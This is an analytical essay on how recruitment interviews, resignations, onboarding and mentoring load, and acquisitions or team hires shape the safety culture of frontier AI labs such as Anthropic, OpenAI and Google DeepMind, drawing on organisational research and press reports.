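### Can an interviewer recognize commitment?

Cable and Judge (1997), in *Interviewers' Perceptions of Person-Organization Fit and Organizational Selection Decisions*, studied 38 recruiters who visited an American university and 93 of the applicants they saw. Recruiters described their organization's values and each applicant's, and applicants described their own. How well a recruiter thought an applicant would fit correlated strongly with the recommendation to hire, at 0.64, but with actual fit at only 0.23.

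With a correlation of 0.23, and assuming normal distributions, 57% of the candidates an interviewer rated in the top half for fit would really fit better than average, against 50% of candidates chosen at random. Of those rated in the top tenth, about 66% would. The correlation comes from campus recruiters judging values in general, and trained interviewers who concentrate on one value might do better. Schneider gives the conventional but sound advice to use structured interviews that the employer has checked against later results. Anthropic's suggested questions are less structured, which makes candidates harder to compare but also makes it harder for them to prepare.

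Billsberry studied actual hiring decisions on 412 applicants to nine British utility companies. Applicants whose values resembled those of employees in the hiring department did slightly better. Resemblance to the values that senior managers ascribed to the company made no difference. All his measures of fit together explained only about 3% of the variation in how far applicants got, and they had no effect until applicants met someone face to face. If the labs work the same way, sales managers will tend to hire people who resemble the sales team, regardless of the values the founders put on the careers page. An interviewer from another function could counteract this. Billsberry concluded that companies should choose their selectors very carefully.

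Candidates can also learn the expected answer. One person wrote on Blind that they had honestly told Anthropic's interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do the most good while building a business that could sustain itself. Later applicants can read the post, which says the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". A defender of the interview could argue that a rehearsed answer still has value, because a candidate who has practiced saying she would give up the stock for safety can hardly claim later that nobody warned her. Some people who dislike the question will also apply elsewhere. A question about a past dilemma is harder to rehearse for than a hypothetical one, because the interviewer can keep asking for details.

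A candidate's honest answer may still be a poor guide to her behavior. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students to another building to give a short talk, which some were assigned to give on the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who believed they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. Being assigned the parable made no significant difference. A release date puts people in a similar hurry. A candidate who sincerely says that she would let the stock fall to zero is predicting how she would feel in a situation she has probably never faced.

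Screening for belief cannot replace giving testers time, but it may make it easier for them to object to a release. If everyone at a lab said when they were hired that safety comes before the share price, a tester who objects can appeal to something her manager has also said, even if the manager said it only to be polite.

Screening may also narrow the range of opinion. *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (Rivera, 2012) found that interviewers at elite professional service firms favored people who shared their leisure interests and way of presenting themselves. At Anthropic the worry is more about shared beliefs. In a February 2026 Bloomberg column, reposted by the blogger englundmacro in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, Parmy Olson credited the company's efficiency partly to its "mission-obsessed culture", but described its concern about safety as a kind of ideology with Amodei as "high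 priest". The candidate who wanted both ethics and a sustainable business held a reasonable view, and a lab could use a few people who will say when it is being cautious only out of habit.

The usual reply is that a lab can select for how people handle disagreement instead of what they think. Boris Cherny, the architect of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that a low ego was a must, and described being ready to think "I'm probably wrong" and throw out an idea. That trait is good in someone who has to hear an objection, but less clearly good in the person raising it, who may need to insist.

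Interviewers who are this bad at judging values may do little to make them uniform, but they could still do harm. The correlations in Cable and Judge suggest that interviewers reject people who seem different and are often mistaken about who is. A lab could then end up with staff who sound alike but disagree about what they would do under pressure.

### Departures as selection in reverse

Resignations also change the share of staff who are committed to the mission. If the little-known lab in the table hires a group that is 67% committed, and committed staff leave at 10% a year while the others leave at 20%, the group will be 72% committed after two years. If the rates are reversed, the committed share will be 61%.

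OpenAI's first large loss of this kind was the group of seven who founded Anthropic. Assuming steady growth, OpenAI had about 190 employees by the end of 2020, and ordinary turnover would have removed seven of them in less than three months. Their departure would barely have changed the retention rate. But the seven included the vice-president of research, Dario Amodei, and the vice-president of safety and policy, Daniela Amodei. They took much of OpenAI's senior support for caution with them to a competitor.

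Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until he resigned in April 2024, estimated that its AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by that August. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named eight people who had recently left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike had left before them, and Leike complained that products had come before safety. Sutskever and Leike had led the "superalignment" team, which was supposed to find ways to control AI far more capable than people, and OpenAI dissolved it after they left.

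At the rate SignalFire found for OpenAI, about 12% of staff leave in eight months, so ordinary turnover would have removed about four of the 30, but Kokotajlo estimates that 14 left. He is one former employee with a strong opinion, and the departures were not independent, since people often follow a boss who leaves. Still, his estimate would have to be far off for this to be normal turnover.

The fourteen may not all have left over safety. Kokotajlo said he could not speak for everyone, but he thought people were "individually giving up". He described a chilling effect on research into the risks of AGI, with communications and lobbying staff gaining influence over what researchers could publish. Schulman gave a different account when he moved to Anthropic that August. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in it. Six months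 later he left Anthropic for a new company. According to Goldman, some safety researchers stayed at OpenAI and moved to other teams where they could do similar work. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its record on safety.

Kokotajlo also warned the people who remained about groupthink. He argued that majority opinion and staff incentives shape which views seem reasonable at a company, so it is unsurprising when a lab concludes that its winning the race to AGI would benefit humanity. Each doubter's departure makes this worse by increasing the majority's share of the staff.

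The public resignations of 2025 and early 2026 had more varied causes. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI and was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left that September. Wired reported that he had told colleagues his team was drifting from research toward advocacy for the company. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned in February 2026 as OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, and argued in The New York Times that advertising would give the company a growing incentive to break its own rules. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics work, left in March over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon.

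Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter. He wrote that the world was in peril from several crises at once and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not name a decision that led him to resign, so the letter is better evidence of strain than of any particular failure.

Only Adler's complaint was mainly about the danger of very capable AI. Hitzig, Cunningham and Kalinowski objected to what OpenAI was selling, publishing or agreeing to, and two of the three did not work on safety. This is a mildly encouraging sign that safety specialists are not the only ones who hold the founders' norms. Kalinowski had joined from Meta in late 2024, long after the founders stopped choosing each recruit.

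### Safety exits and ordinary turnover

The few resignations over safety reported each year are a tiny part of all departures. At SignalFire's rates, a company the size of OpenAI in March 2026 loses about 800 people a year, and Anthropic would have lost roughly 400 in the year to September 2026. Most of them presumably left for ordinary reasons. Newspapers report resignations over safety because they are unusual, so counting headlines will exaggerate the share of staff who leave for that reason.

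Good overall retention also doesn't show that the safety staff are content. If a lab with 5,000 employees lost half of its 100 alignment researchers in a year, those departures would add only one percentage point to its attrition rate.

Anthropic's higher retention doesn't clearly show that its screening works either, although MokaHR interprets it that way. Google DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its hires for two years with no publicly known interview of the same kind. Some of DeepMind's British staff have had contracts that delay a move to a competitor, however, which may raise its figure. Stock that vests over several years and keeps rising in value also gives people a reason to stay, even if they have stopped believing in the mission. SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. This fits the idea that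 the mission attracts people, but Anthropic was also smaller, and its shares had more room to grow.

Former employees' silence is also hard to interpret. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, believing he would lose most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the agreements, Altman apologized and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's equity. Some employees who left quietly before then may have shared Kokotajlo's complaints.

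## Onboarding, mentoring and leaders' messages

Even a lab that hires carefully brings in people who don't know how it handles safety objections. How much they learn in their first year depends on who teaches them and how many newcomers each teacher has.

### Ways to bring people in

John Van Maanen and his MIT colleague Schein wrote the standard account of this teaching, *Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (1977). It describes choices that an organization makes, deliberately or not, when someone joins. The organization can teach newcomers in groups or one at a time (collective or individual). It can keep them apart from regular staff while they learn, or put them straight to work (formal or informal). It can give them an experienced person to copy, or nobody (serial or disjunctive). It also chooses whether the steps follow a set order and timetable, and whether to affirm newcomers'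 identities or try to change them.

A recruit who spends the first week in a classroom with sixty others hears about the safety framework in a lecture. Another, seated beside a colleague with three years' experience in releases, sees the norm applied when she tells a product manager that a launch has to wait. But if she says that testers always complain and the launch should go ahead, the recruit will probably learn that norm just as well.

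According to the theory, individual and informal teaching passes on whatever the teachers believe. It also holds that people taught in classes and by established role models tend to carry on a role as they received it. Ashforth and Saks, in *Socialization tactics*, found some support for this among business school graduates surveyed four and ten months into new jobs. Graduates with a more structured introduction felt more committed to their employer and thought less about quitting, but made fewer attempts to change how the job was done.

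A lab would want a new tester to adopt the habit of reporting dangerous results, but also to invent new tests as the models change. Schein called this combination "creative individualism", in which a newcomer accepts the few norms that the organization can't do without and feels free to reject the rest. At a lab, those norms would include the duty to report but not the founders' list of likely dangers.

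### What the studies found

*Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (Bauer, Bodner and colleagues, 2007) combined the results of 70 studies and found that structured introductions helped newcomers adjust, but it did not examine how colleagues affect adjustment. *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues, 2024) combined 183 studies and included mentors and managers. It measured adjustment by whether newcomers felt accepted, understood their role, felt able to do the job and thought they fitted in.

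The last column of the table converts the correlations in the same way as for Cable and Judge's recruiters. It shows the percentage of newcomers in the top half for an experience who would also be in the top half for adjustment. A figure of 50% would mean no connection.

| Newcomers' experience | Correlation with adjustment | Share who adjust better than average |
|---|---|---|
| Group teaching, apart from regular staff | 0.10 to 0.30 | 53% to 60% |
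| Set steps and timetable | 0.23 to 0.43 | 57% to 64% |
| Role models and affirmation | 0.29 to 0.47 | 59% to 66% |
| Mentoring and support from colleagues | 0.22 to 0.38 | 57% to 62% |
| Undermining by colleagues | −0.39 to −0.50 | 33% to 37% |

Support from other people helped newcomers more than classroom training did. Bauer and colleagues called mentoring and support arguably the most important influence on successful onboarding. Undermining had the largest correlations, though they come from few studies.

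Correlations like these could arise partly because newcomers who are settling in well attract more help. Only 40% of the studies collected data from anyone besides the newcomers, and in the rest a cheerful person may have given high ratings to both her mentor and her own progress. More importantly for a lab, none of the four measures concerns safety. On a team that ignores its testers, good mentoring would help a newcomer feel accepted, know exactly what her boss wants, do it well and think that she belongs.

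### The mentor shortage

If a lab of 1,000 people triples in a year and loses 10% of its original staff, 900 people stay and 2,100 newcomers join them. Each person who stayed has 2.3 newcomers to bring on. In general the number is

g / (1 − a) − 1

where g is the growth factor and a is attrition, as in the tenure formula. At Anthropic's growth in the year to September 2026, it comes to about two. At a lab that grows by 10% and has the same attrition, it is 0.2.

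Newcomers arrive over time, so one mentor can take several in turn. The next table assumes steady growth, 10% attrition, and three months of mentoring for each newcomer, with one newcomer per mentor at a time.

| | Lab growing 10% a year | Lab tripling every year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in their first three months | 5% | 26% |
| Share of people with a year's tenure who must be mentoring at any time | 6% | 87% |
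| The same, if six months' tenure is enough to mentor | 5% | 47% |

The slow-growing lab can choose its best teachers and rest them afterwards, while the tripling lab has to use nearly everyone who has been there for a year, including those who teach badly or care little about the norm. Letting people mentor after six months almost halves the load but lengthens the chain of mentors between the founders and the latest recruit. Over four years, the chain could have eight links instead of four. If each link passed on 90% of what it received, the last newcomer would get 43% of the original instead of 66%.

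Epstein (1983), in *Socialization practices and their consequences*, concluded that growth had left a computer company with too few role models, even though it was growing much more slowly than today's labs. The firm had grown by more than 20% a year for six years. She interviewed 13 supervisors in its main engineering group, which she called LINC. Only about a third of the 200 or so supervisors had been in the role for at least a year, and she concluded that the people teaching newcomers were probably fairly new themselves. One supervisor told her about a newcomer who arrived on his first day to find that the person who had hired him had left the company.

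LINC gave some newcomers official mentors, but mainly to help with technical work. Supervisors said that people learned about career options "by osmosis" and described the place as sink or swim. Most thought this suited the creative people they hired, and one said that good people didn't flounder. Another said that many people failed and that it was the company's fault. These accounts come from thirteen supervisors, so they can't show how newcomers experienced this, but LINC suggests that a fast-growing firm may respond to a shortage of mentors by leaving newcomers to manage on their own.

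### From apprenticeship to courses and documents

The other response is to teach in bulk, which takes far less staff time. If a mentor gives each newcomer four hours a week for three months, 2,100 newcomers take about 109,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for 55 people. A two-day course in classes of 50 takes fewer than 700 hours of teaching. A slow-growing lab with 200 newcomers needs only about five people's worth of mentoring, so it can easily keep its apprenticeships.

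Group teaching away from the job is the cheapest method, but it has the weakest correlations in the meta-analysis. A lab can still include role models in a course. The tester who held up a release, for example, could teach the class and describe what she found and who argued with her.

Little is publicly known about what the labs' new-hire programmes contain. Epstein counted the recruiting interview as the start of socialization, which would make Anthropic's culture interview part of its onboarding. *Reflections on OpenAI* thanks eight teammates by name for teaching its writer how to work there, and mentions no training course. When he asked about the next quarter's plan, someone told him it didn't exist.

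Founding documents can also serve as teaching texts, as OpenAI's Charter did when promotion depended partly on absorbing it. Safety frameworks are more practical, and a lab can give the same text to every new employee as it grows. But a framework records the outcome of a debate without the debate itself. A newcomer who reads that a certain test result triggers a safeguard won't learn that the people who wrote the rule nearly chose a different threshold, or what worried the person who lost the argument.

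New hires would probably learn more from studying past decisions than from the rules alone. An instructor could give them the facts the lab had shortly before a planned release, ask whether they would delay it, and then tell them what the lab did and whether it regretted the decision. This takes longer than handing out a document, and the lab would have to be willing to show its mistakes to hundreds of new employees.

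### What leaders tell their staff

Leaders can reach thousands of newcomers directly, without going through mentors. Dario Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that nearly 40% of his time went into "making sure the culture of Anthropic is good", according to Founded's *Inside the $380 billion AI lab, hard decisions are discussed openly*. In early 2026, about 2,500 people dialled in twice a month to a meeting called Dario Vision Quest. Amodei uses no slides and talks for about an hour through a dense memo he has written, covering product bets, world events and the company's own missteps. He also writes long posts on Slack, and employees write long replies.

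This is a serious effort, and it addresses one weakness in the worked example, where the founders' influence might halve when a lab triples its staff. A talk takes Amodei an hour whether 300 or 5,300 people listen. Newcomers can also read the memos and Slack threads to catch up on arguments from before they joined.

One-to-one conversation doesn't scale the way company-wide messages do. If Amodei gave each of 5,300 employees one five-minute reply, it would take him about 440 hours. At 40% of a 50-hour week, that would use all the time he gives to culture for 22 weeks. Newcomers hear him for about 24 hours a year but spend perhaps 2,000 hours at work among colleagues, who will sometimes disagree with him.

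The engineer wrote that several OpenAI executives regularly joined in on Slack and that there were "no absentee leaders". Nearly everything at the company happened on Slack, and he received only about ten emails in his whole time there. A new engineer could therefore watch an executive react to an ordinary problem, which probably teaches more about what the company rewards than a speech does. But Slack was split into several workspaces with different permissions, so newcomers could not see everything.

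Some evidence suggests that praising the company is a poor way to welcome new hires. Bauer and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Daniel Cable and others, in which newcomers did better when the organization celebrated what they brought to it than when it talked about its own greatness. A lab with a grand mission might easily make that mistake in its first-day speech.

Good messages also can't make up for unstable management. In June 2026, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that the company's communication about reorganizing its AI division had been "atrocious". But he also wrote that the company had shaken up the managers who gave people stability, and that a "boom/bust cycle of hiring" had left whole teams without support.

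### When the colleague is an AI agent

Programmers have long picked up a company's habits through code review, in which a colleague reads and comments on a proposed change before it goes into the product. If a new engineer writes a feature that lets a model open any web page by default, a reviewer might ask her to switch it off until someone has tested it for prompt injection. That comment teaches her a safety norm, which she will probably remember better than if she had heard it in a lecture.

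By 2026, engineers at Anthropic were working largely with AI agents. Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for the company's Claude Code and Cowork teams, said the Claude Code team had begun to feel that working with agents so much could be lonely (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*). The team started holding hackathons and lunches where engineers program in pairs. Fung thought both had worked, and said she learned something every time she watched someone work.

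Fung was talking about loneliness. She didn't say that code review had changed or that anyone had become less careful, so an effect on safety norms is a guess, though a plausible one. A newcomer may now spend her first months checking an agent's work, before a colleague has commented on much of her own. She may also ask the agent the questions she would have asked the engineer at the next desk. That relieves the shortage of mentors but removes conversations in which a veteran might have mentioned why the team is careful about web access.

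The lunches may not replace those conversations. An Anthropic spokesperson said pairing used to mean working through a hard problem together and now increasingly means seeing how a colleague uses the tools. Someone could become very good with the tools this way without ever hearing two colleagues argue about whether a feature is safe.

Agents could also spread norms more reliably than people do. If a lab instructs its coding agent to question every feature that opens the web by default, the agent can do so for thousands of engineers, including those whose mentors were too busy. The engineer from OpenAI similarly concluded that large codebases need more guardrails as more people work on them, so that the code works by default and is hard to misuse. But a person still has to notice dangers that nobody anticipated, and one Anthropic employee said that on days when everything broke, "I realize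 I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

### Telling stated values from enacted ones

Amodei could give the same talks at a lab where testers' objections usually change nothing, but newcomers there would soon learn to discount what he said. In a Michigan State University dissertation that tested several models on 85 newly hired managers at a hotel company, Hart complained that research on socialization tactics overlooked the informal and sometimes unsanctioned teaching that accompanies official teaching. Hart also complained that this research paid little attention to the content of official messages.

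Epstein faced the same difficulty at LINC, where she had asked supervisors how they brought people in. She wrote that a researcher would have to compare their accounts with those of newcomers to find out what the supervisors actually did. She could make only a limited comparison, using interviews someone else had done at the firm, but it showed many similarities. Official accounts can therefore be accurate, at least about matters as harmless as career advice.

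A lab could run a better comparison with fairly little effort by asking newcomers on their first day, and again after three months, what they think happens to someone who asks to delay a release. Everyone hears the same talks from the chief executive, so if answers diverge between teams after people arrive, managers and colleagues are the likelier cause. The lab could then check the answers against its records of real objections, including how often a release was delayed and whether the people who objected were later promoted. At OpenAI, according to the engineer, leaders had mostly risen by having good ideas and carrying them out, and it isn't obvious how a company that promotes on that basis gives credit to someone who stopped a bad idea.

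The replies to Amodei's Slack posts might be more revealing than the posts. If a recent hire disagreed with him in a thread and a decision changed as a result, everyone who read it would have learned that objecting at Anthropic can change decisions.

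## Group hires, acquisitions and mergers that bring in outside cultures

An engineer who joins a lab alone will see within weeks how its existing staff react when a tester objects to a release. If she joins with eleven former colleagues and their old manager, she may spend her first year among people who still react as they did at their last company.

### Four routes into a lab

| Route | What the lab takes on | Did the staff choose the lab? | Whom they work beside at first |
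|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hires from one source firm | People who arrive one at a time over months or years | Yes | Mostly the lab's existing staff |
| Team hire | Several colleagues who move at about the same time | Yes | Largely one another |
| Acqui-hire | A start-up, or a licence to its technology, mainly to get its staff | Rarely, apart from the founders | One another, often under the same managers |
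| Full merger | A whole organization, with its managers, rules and products | No | Almost the same people as before |

These routes can overlap. If a lab hires from the same company for long enough, each new arrival will join old colleagues, and individual hiring starts to resemble a team hire. Licence deals also look much like acquisitions. In 2024 Amazon licensed the technology of Adept, an AI start-up in San Francisco, and hired its chief executive and key employees. Three US senators then called for an investigation into such deals, according to ABC News' *UK competition watchdog clears Microsoft's hiring of AI startup's core staff*.

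*Startup Acquisitions* (2023) models two rival firms that could each buy the same start-up. Either may buy it mainly to keep it from the other, even if the deal looks unprofitable on its own. A lab that acquires a team to keep it from a rival has little reason to consider whether the team's habits will fit its own.

### Why people who arrive together keep their norms

People who move alone also bring old habits. In a summary for NYU Stern, Gina Dokko, Steffanie Wilk and Nancy Rothbard describe their study of call-centre workers at a large American insurer. Related experience helped new hires by giving them useful knowledge and skill. After accounting for that knowledge, the researchers found that experience was associated with worse performance, which they attributed to habits that didn't suit the new employer. Their example is a claims adjuster used to haggling who joins an insurer that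 charges more and promises better service. The drawback was smaller for adaptable people and for those who felt they fitted in.

Coworkers will soon object to an adjuster who haggles when nobody else in the office does. But if the whole office came from her old company, haggling stays normal, and anyone who stops stands out.

The worked example, in which newcomers take half of their first-year views from colleagues, illustrates how much this might matter. If a newcomer arrives at 0.3 in a lab with an average of 0.9, she reaches 0.74 when she works among the lab's own staff, but only 0.44 among former colleagues who also arrived at 0.3. If their old manager came too and halves the leaders' influence, she reaches only 0.37.

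Groups also develop a shared language that outsiders misread. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer (2003) had pairs of people play the manager and employee of a small firm. Both had the same set of pictures, and the manager had to describe some of them so that the employee could pick them out quickly. Each pair invented its own shorthand. After two firms merged, one manager had to direct two employees, one of whom had learned a different shorthand, and performance fell. Participants had overestimated how well the merged firm would do, and they blamed members of the other firm for the problems rather than their different shorthands.

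Merging companies may use the word "blocker" differently. At one it may mean that a release stops, and at the other that somebody should look at the problem soon. After the merger, a tester who writes "blocker" and sees the release go ahead may conclude that her new colleagues are reckless, when they think they followed her advice.

Shared habits can also help a group do good work. *Can They Take It With Them?*, a study of star security analysts, found that those who changed employers alone had among the largest declines in performance, while those who moved with teammates had no significant decline. This suggests why a lab might prefer to hire a whole team, even though a team's habits are harder to change. The study measured performance, not norms.

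### How long acquired staff stay

Acquired employees may keep their old norms, but many don't stay long. *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) uses US Census records to compare 230,000 employees of 3,700 acquired high-technology start-ups with 1.6 million regular hires made by the same buyers in the same years. It excludes the founders and earliest employees, who might have had a say in the sale. In the first year after the acquisition, 34% of the acquired staff left, compared with 12% of similar regular hires.

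If a lab gained 100 people through an acquisition and 100 through ordinary hiring, 66 of the acquired staff and 88 of the ordinary hires would still be there a year later. The gap narrowed over the next two years, as the acquired staff who remained were increasingly those who found that the new company suited them.

J. Daniel Kim, then at the Wharton School, thought acquired staff left more often than ordinary hires mainly because they had not chosen their new employer. To test this, he rated companies as more entrepreneurial if their former employees tended to go on to start-ups rather than older firms. He counted a mismatch whenever someone came from a more entrepreneurial company than the buyer. Ordinary hires with a mismatch were about as likely to stay as those without one, presumably because they knew what the company was like when they joined. Among acquired staff, a mismatch widened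 the gap in departures with ordinary hires by about 50% in the first year and about 140% by the third.

The best-paid quarter of acquired staff were especially likely to leave, but only from the second year. Kim suggested that they may have waited for their first shares to vest. Each acquisition a buyer had already made reduced the departures linked to a mismatch by about 0.9 percentage points, but experienced buyers were no better at avoiding mismatched start-ups.

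His records don't distinguish people who quit from people the buyer dismissed. He reduced this problem by counting only those who had worked for the buyer for at least two quarters. Acquired staff who left were not noticeably more likely than other leavers to become unemployed. If buyers had wanted only the technology, start-ups with patents might have lost more people than those without, but they didn't.

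In a later version of the study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, the gap was smaller for people who had worked at the start-up longer, for teams whose founders stayed together, and for start-ups that the buyer ran as separate units. These conditions should also help the team's old norms survive. A lab may therefore lose more of an acquired team if it breaks the team up to spread the lab's own norms.

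The departures could change the mix of norms. One former start-up employee told Kim that at big firms "the priority is minimizing mistakes", while small companies "swing for the fences". If people who dislike careful procedures leave first, the acquired staff who remain could be more cautious than the group that arrived. At a lab that moves faster than the company it bought, the more cautious people might leave first instead. Kim had no data on how careful the employees were.

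### Cultural fit in mergers

Research on mergers doesn't support a general rule that cultural differences do harm. *Do Cultural Differences Matter in Mergers and Acquisitions?* combined 46 studies covering 10,710 deals and found that cultural differences had different, sometimes opposite, effects on how well the staff came together, how much of the expected benefit the firms achieved, and what shareholders gained. The effects also depended on how related the two businesses were and on the kind of cultural difference.

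The clearest costs concern differences in national culture. Ahern, Daminelli and Fracassi compared pairs of countries with fairly similar cultures (the 25th percentile of distance) to pairs with very different ones (the 75th). The greater distance in trust or individualism reduced the two firms' combined stock market gains by 25% to 30% of the median gain, or more than $50 million for firms of average size. But stock price reactions mostly reflect investors' expectations, and most of the labs' recent deals were between American companies.

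How the merged company behaves afterwards may matter more. A survey of executives and managers in 129 mergers between American corporations, described by Rice Business, found that productivity depended on whether the new firm's actions matched its stated values. This suggests that a lab would do more damage by telling acquired staff that safety comes first and then overruling their first objection than by promising them less.

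Carroll, whose simulations with Harrison also cover mergers, distrusted predictions based on the content of the two cultures. He told LaPlante that people can make up a story to justify any merger, because similar companies supposedly get along and different ones complement each other. People could just as easily explain afterwards why merging with a rocket company or a social network was bound to make an AI lab more or less careful.

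### Individual and team hires

The largest known flow from one company into a frontier lab is from Meta to OpenAI. In 2025 The Information found about 630 OpenAI employees on LinkedIn who had previously worked at Meta, or about a fifth of OpenAI's staff. They had their own Slack channel. If OpenAI assigned people to teams at random, a Meta veteran on a team of 17 would have about three others as teammates, and probably more in infrastructure. Simo, who spent a decade at Meta and rose to run Facebook, addressed worries about the number of Meta hires at her first all-hands meeting. She said she didn't want to repeat her time at Meta, but not everyone was reassured.

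Hires from Meta certainly brought engineering habits with them. *Reflections on OpenAI* mentions a copy of Meta's TAO data store and an effort to consolidate login identity that reminded French-Owen of Meta. He also wrote that OpenAI resembled early Meta, with a hugely popular app, immature infrastructure and a desire to move quickly, so some of the resemblance may come from having the same problems. Meta was not the only influence. He found libraries written by ten-year Google veterans alongside throwaway code from people who had just finished their doctorates.

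Neither account describes a safety decision that went differently because the people making it came from Meta. The Information's reporters connected the influx to Meta's methods for increasing revenue and users. The worry that people who learned to value growth at Meta will resist delays is reasonable, but it is an inference.

Anthropic's best-known recruits of 2026 came from a wider range of employers. CRN's *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (2026) lists five people from five different employers, including Eric Boyd, who spent 17 years at Microsoft and now runs Anthropic's infrastructure. Boyd praised Anthropic's culture as committed to its mission, as a new executive would be expected to do. Five executives can't represent thousands of hires, but people hired from many companies are less likely than people hired from one to find colleagues who share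 their old habits.

Some researchers move between labs as a team. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai left Google DeepMind, opened OpenAI's Zurich office in late 2024, and joined Meta in 2025, according to The Decoder. They had little time to learn OpenAI's norms, and in a new office they had few veterans to learn them from. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI in January 2026 from Thinking Machines Lab, where all three had been on the founding team, according to Kahn and Goldman (2026). They already knew OpenAI's norms, but those may have changed because the company had grown so much while they were away. The reports are about jobs and rivalry, so any effect of either move on safety is a guess.

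In 2025, Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence team. It also hired at least ten researchers from OpenAI, according to Sherwood News. Those named by Fortune (2025) had worked on voice, perception, synthetic data and post-training, the stage at which developers usually teach a model what to refuse. Some of them may have brought experience in making models safer, but their job titles don't show what they would do if safety delayed a launch.

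Sam Altman predicted that Meta's approach would cause "very deep cultural problems", though he was hardly neutral, since he was losing staff to Meta at the time. Bosworth's later criticism of the AI division's reorganization gives the prediction some support, but he complained about unstable management, not safety. The Scale deal could matter more than the individual hires, because Wang entered at the top, where Schein thought outsiders were most likely to change a culture.

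### Acqui-hires and purchases

In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all of the team at Inflection, the company behind the chatbot Pi, including its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, according to the *Summary of phase 1 decision* by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. Microsoft also bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. The regulator treated the deal as a merger but cleared it because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. According to Bird & Bird's *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval?*, the regulator reasoned that Microsoft had acquired the team's "collective know-how", which it would not have gained by hiring the same number of people who had not worked together.

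The regulator had no reason to examine Inflection's safety norms. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, and in 2023 he published *The Coming Wave*, a book about the dangers of AI and biotechnology, so Microsoft may have gained more concern about AI than it lost. Whether his arrival changed any decision at Microsoft is unknown.

In September 2025, OpenAI agreed to pay $1.1 billion for Statsig, whose software lets companies test product changes on samples of users. Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, who had spent about ten years at Meta, became chief technology officer of OpenAI's Applications division under Simo, adding to the influence of Meta veterans. OpenAI said Statsig would keep operating independently in Seattle, which, based on Kim's evidence, should help retain its staff. Earlier that year, OpenAI had agreed to buy io, a hardware company that former Apple designer Jony Ive co-founded, for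 about $6.5 billion. In 2026, it announced the purchase of Promptfoo, which makes tools for finding security weaknesses in AI applications.

Anthropic's deals have been smaller. In August 2025 it hired the founders and much of the team of Humanloop, a start-up whose tools helped businesses evaluate AI models. That December it bought Bun, which makes software that Claude Code runs on, and in early 2026 it bought Vercept, which worked on AI that operates a computer. Even if a lab gives every applicant a culture interview, staff who join through an acquisition can bypass it because they never applied. The lab can interview them too, but rejecting many of them would defeat the purpose of the deal.

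These deals show what OpenAI and Anthropic wanted, but not how the people who joined respond to safety objections. Promptfoo and Humanloop are the most likely to have brought useful habits, because their staff found faults in AI systems for a living. A dozen people can't noticeably change the average attitude to safety in a lab of 2,000. A small group's norms matter most when it controls something many colleagues rely on, as Bun's developers do.

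### Two mergers

In April 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain under Demis Hassabis. DeepMind was based in London and had considerable independence, while Brain was based mainly in California and worked more closely with Google's products. Sundar Pichai said the merger would speed up Google's progress in AI, so any later change in caution could come from the race with OpenAI as easily as from mixing the two staffs.

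After DeepMind merged with Google Brain, the combined lab set up a new safety and alignment organization in early 2024 and published its first safety framework that May. These are artifacts in Schein's sense, and they fit the view that growth brings formal safeguards. There is also some evidence that an older DeepMind norm survived the merger. TIME reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 employees, about 5% of the lab, had signed a letter urging Google to end its contracts with military organizations. DeepMind's founders had wanted to keep their technology out of military use when Google bought the company, and a minority of staff still appealed to that commitment. We can't tell from the number of signatures whether the commitment had spread to people from Brain.

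SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, less than a year after xAI merged with the social network X. The deal brought an AI lab into a company with a much longer record of managing physical danger. SpaceX flies astronauts for NASA and needs government licences for its launches. But it also deliberately flies uncrewed prototypes that may explode, so that engineers can learn from the failures, and a 2023 Reuters investigation documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries among its workers. SpaceX's safety norms evidently vary with the kind of danger, and none were designed for chatbots.

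Elon Musk already controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so xAI's staff did not gain a leader with different priorities. Whether SpaceX's flight engineers have influenced how xAI tests its models can only be inferred. Departures may leave less of xAI's own culture in place. Co-founder Ross Nordeen joined Anthropic in May, according to CRN.

### Are outsiders less careful?

Some professions train people to be more careful than most AI researchers, although the dilution claim usually assumes that newcomers care less about safety than existing staff. That assumption may hold for a typical hire from a consumer technology company. Security engineers, however, learn to assume that somebody will attack whatever they build, and engineers who write software for aircraft or medical devices learn to document how they tested each requirement before release. NASA runs a system through which pilots in the United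 States can confidentially report their own mistakes. Anca Dragan, who took over Google DeepMind's safety and alignment organization in 2024, had worked at the self-driving car company Waymo, where a software error can kill a pedestrian.

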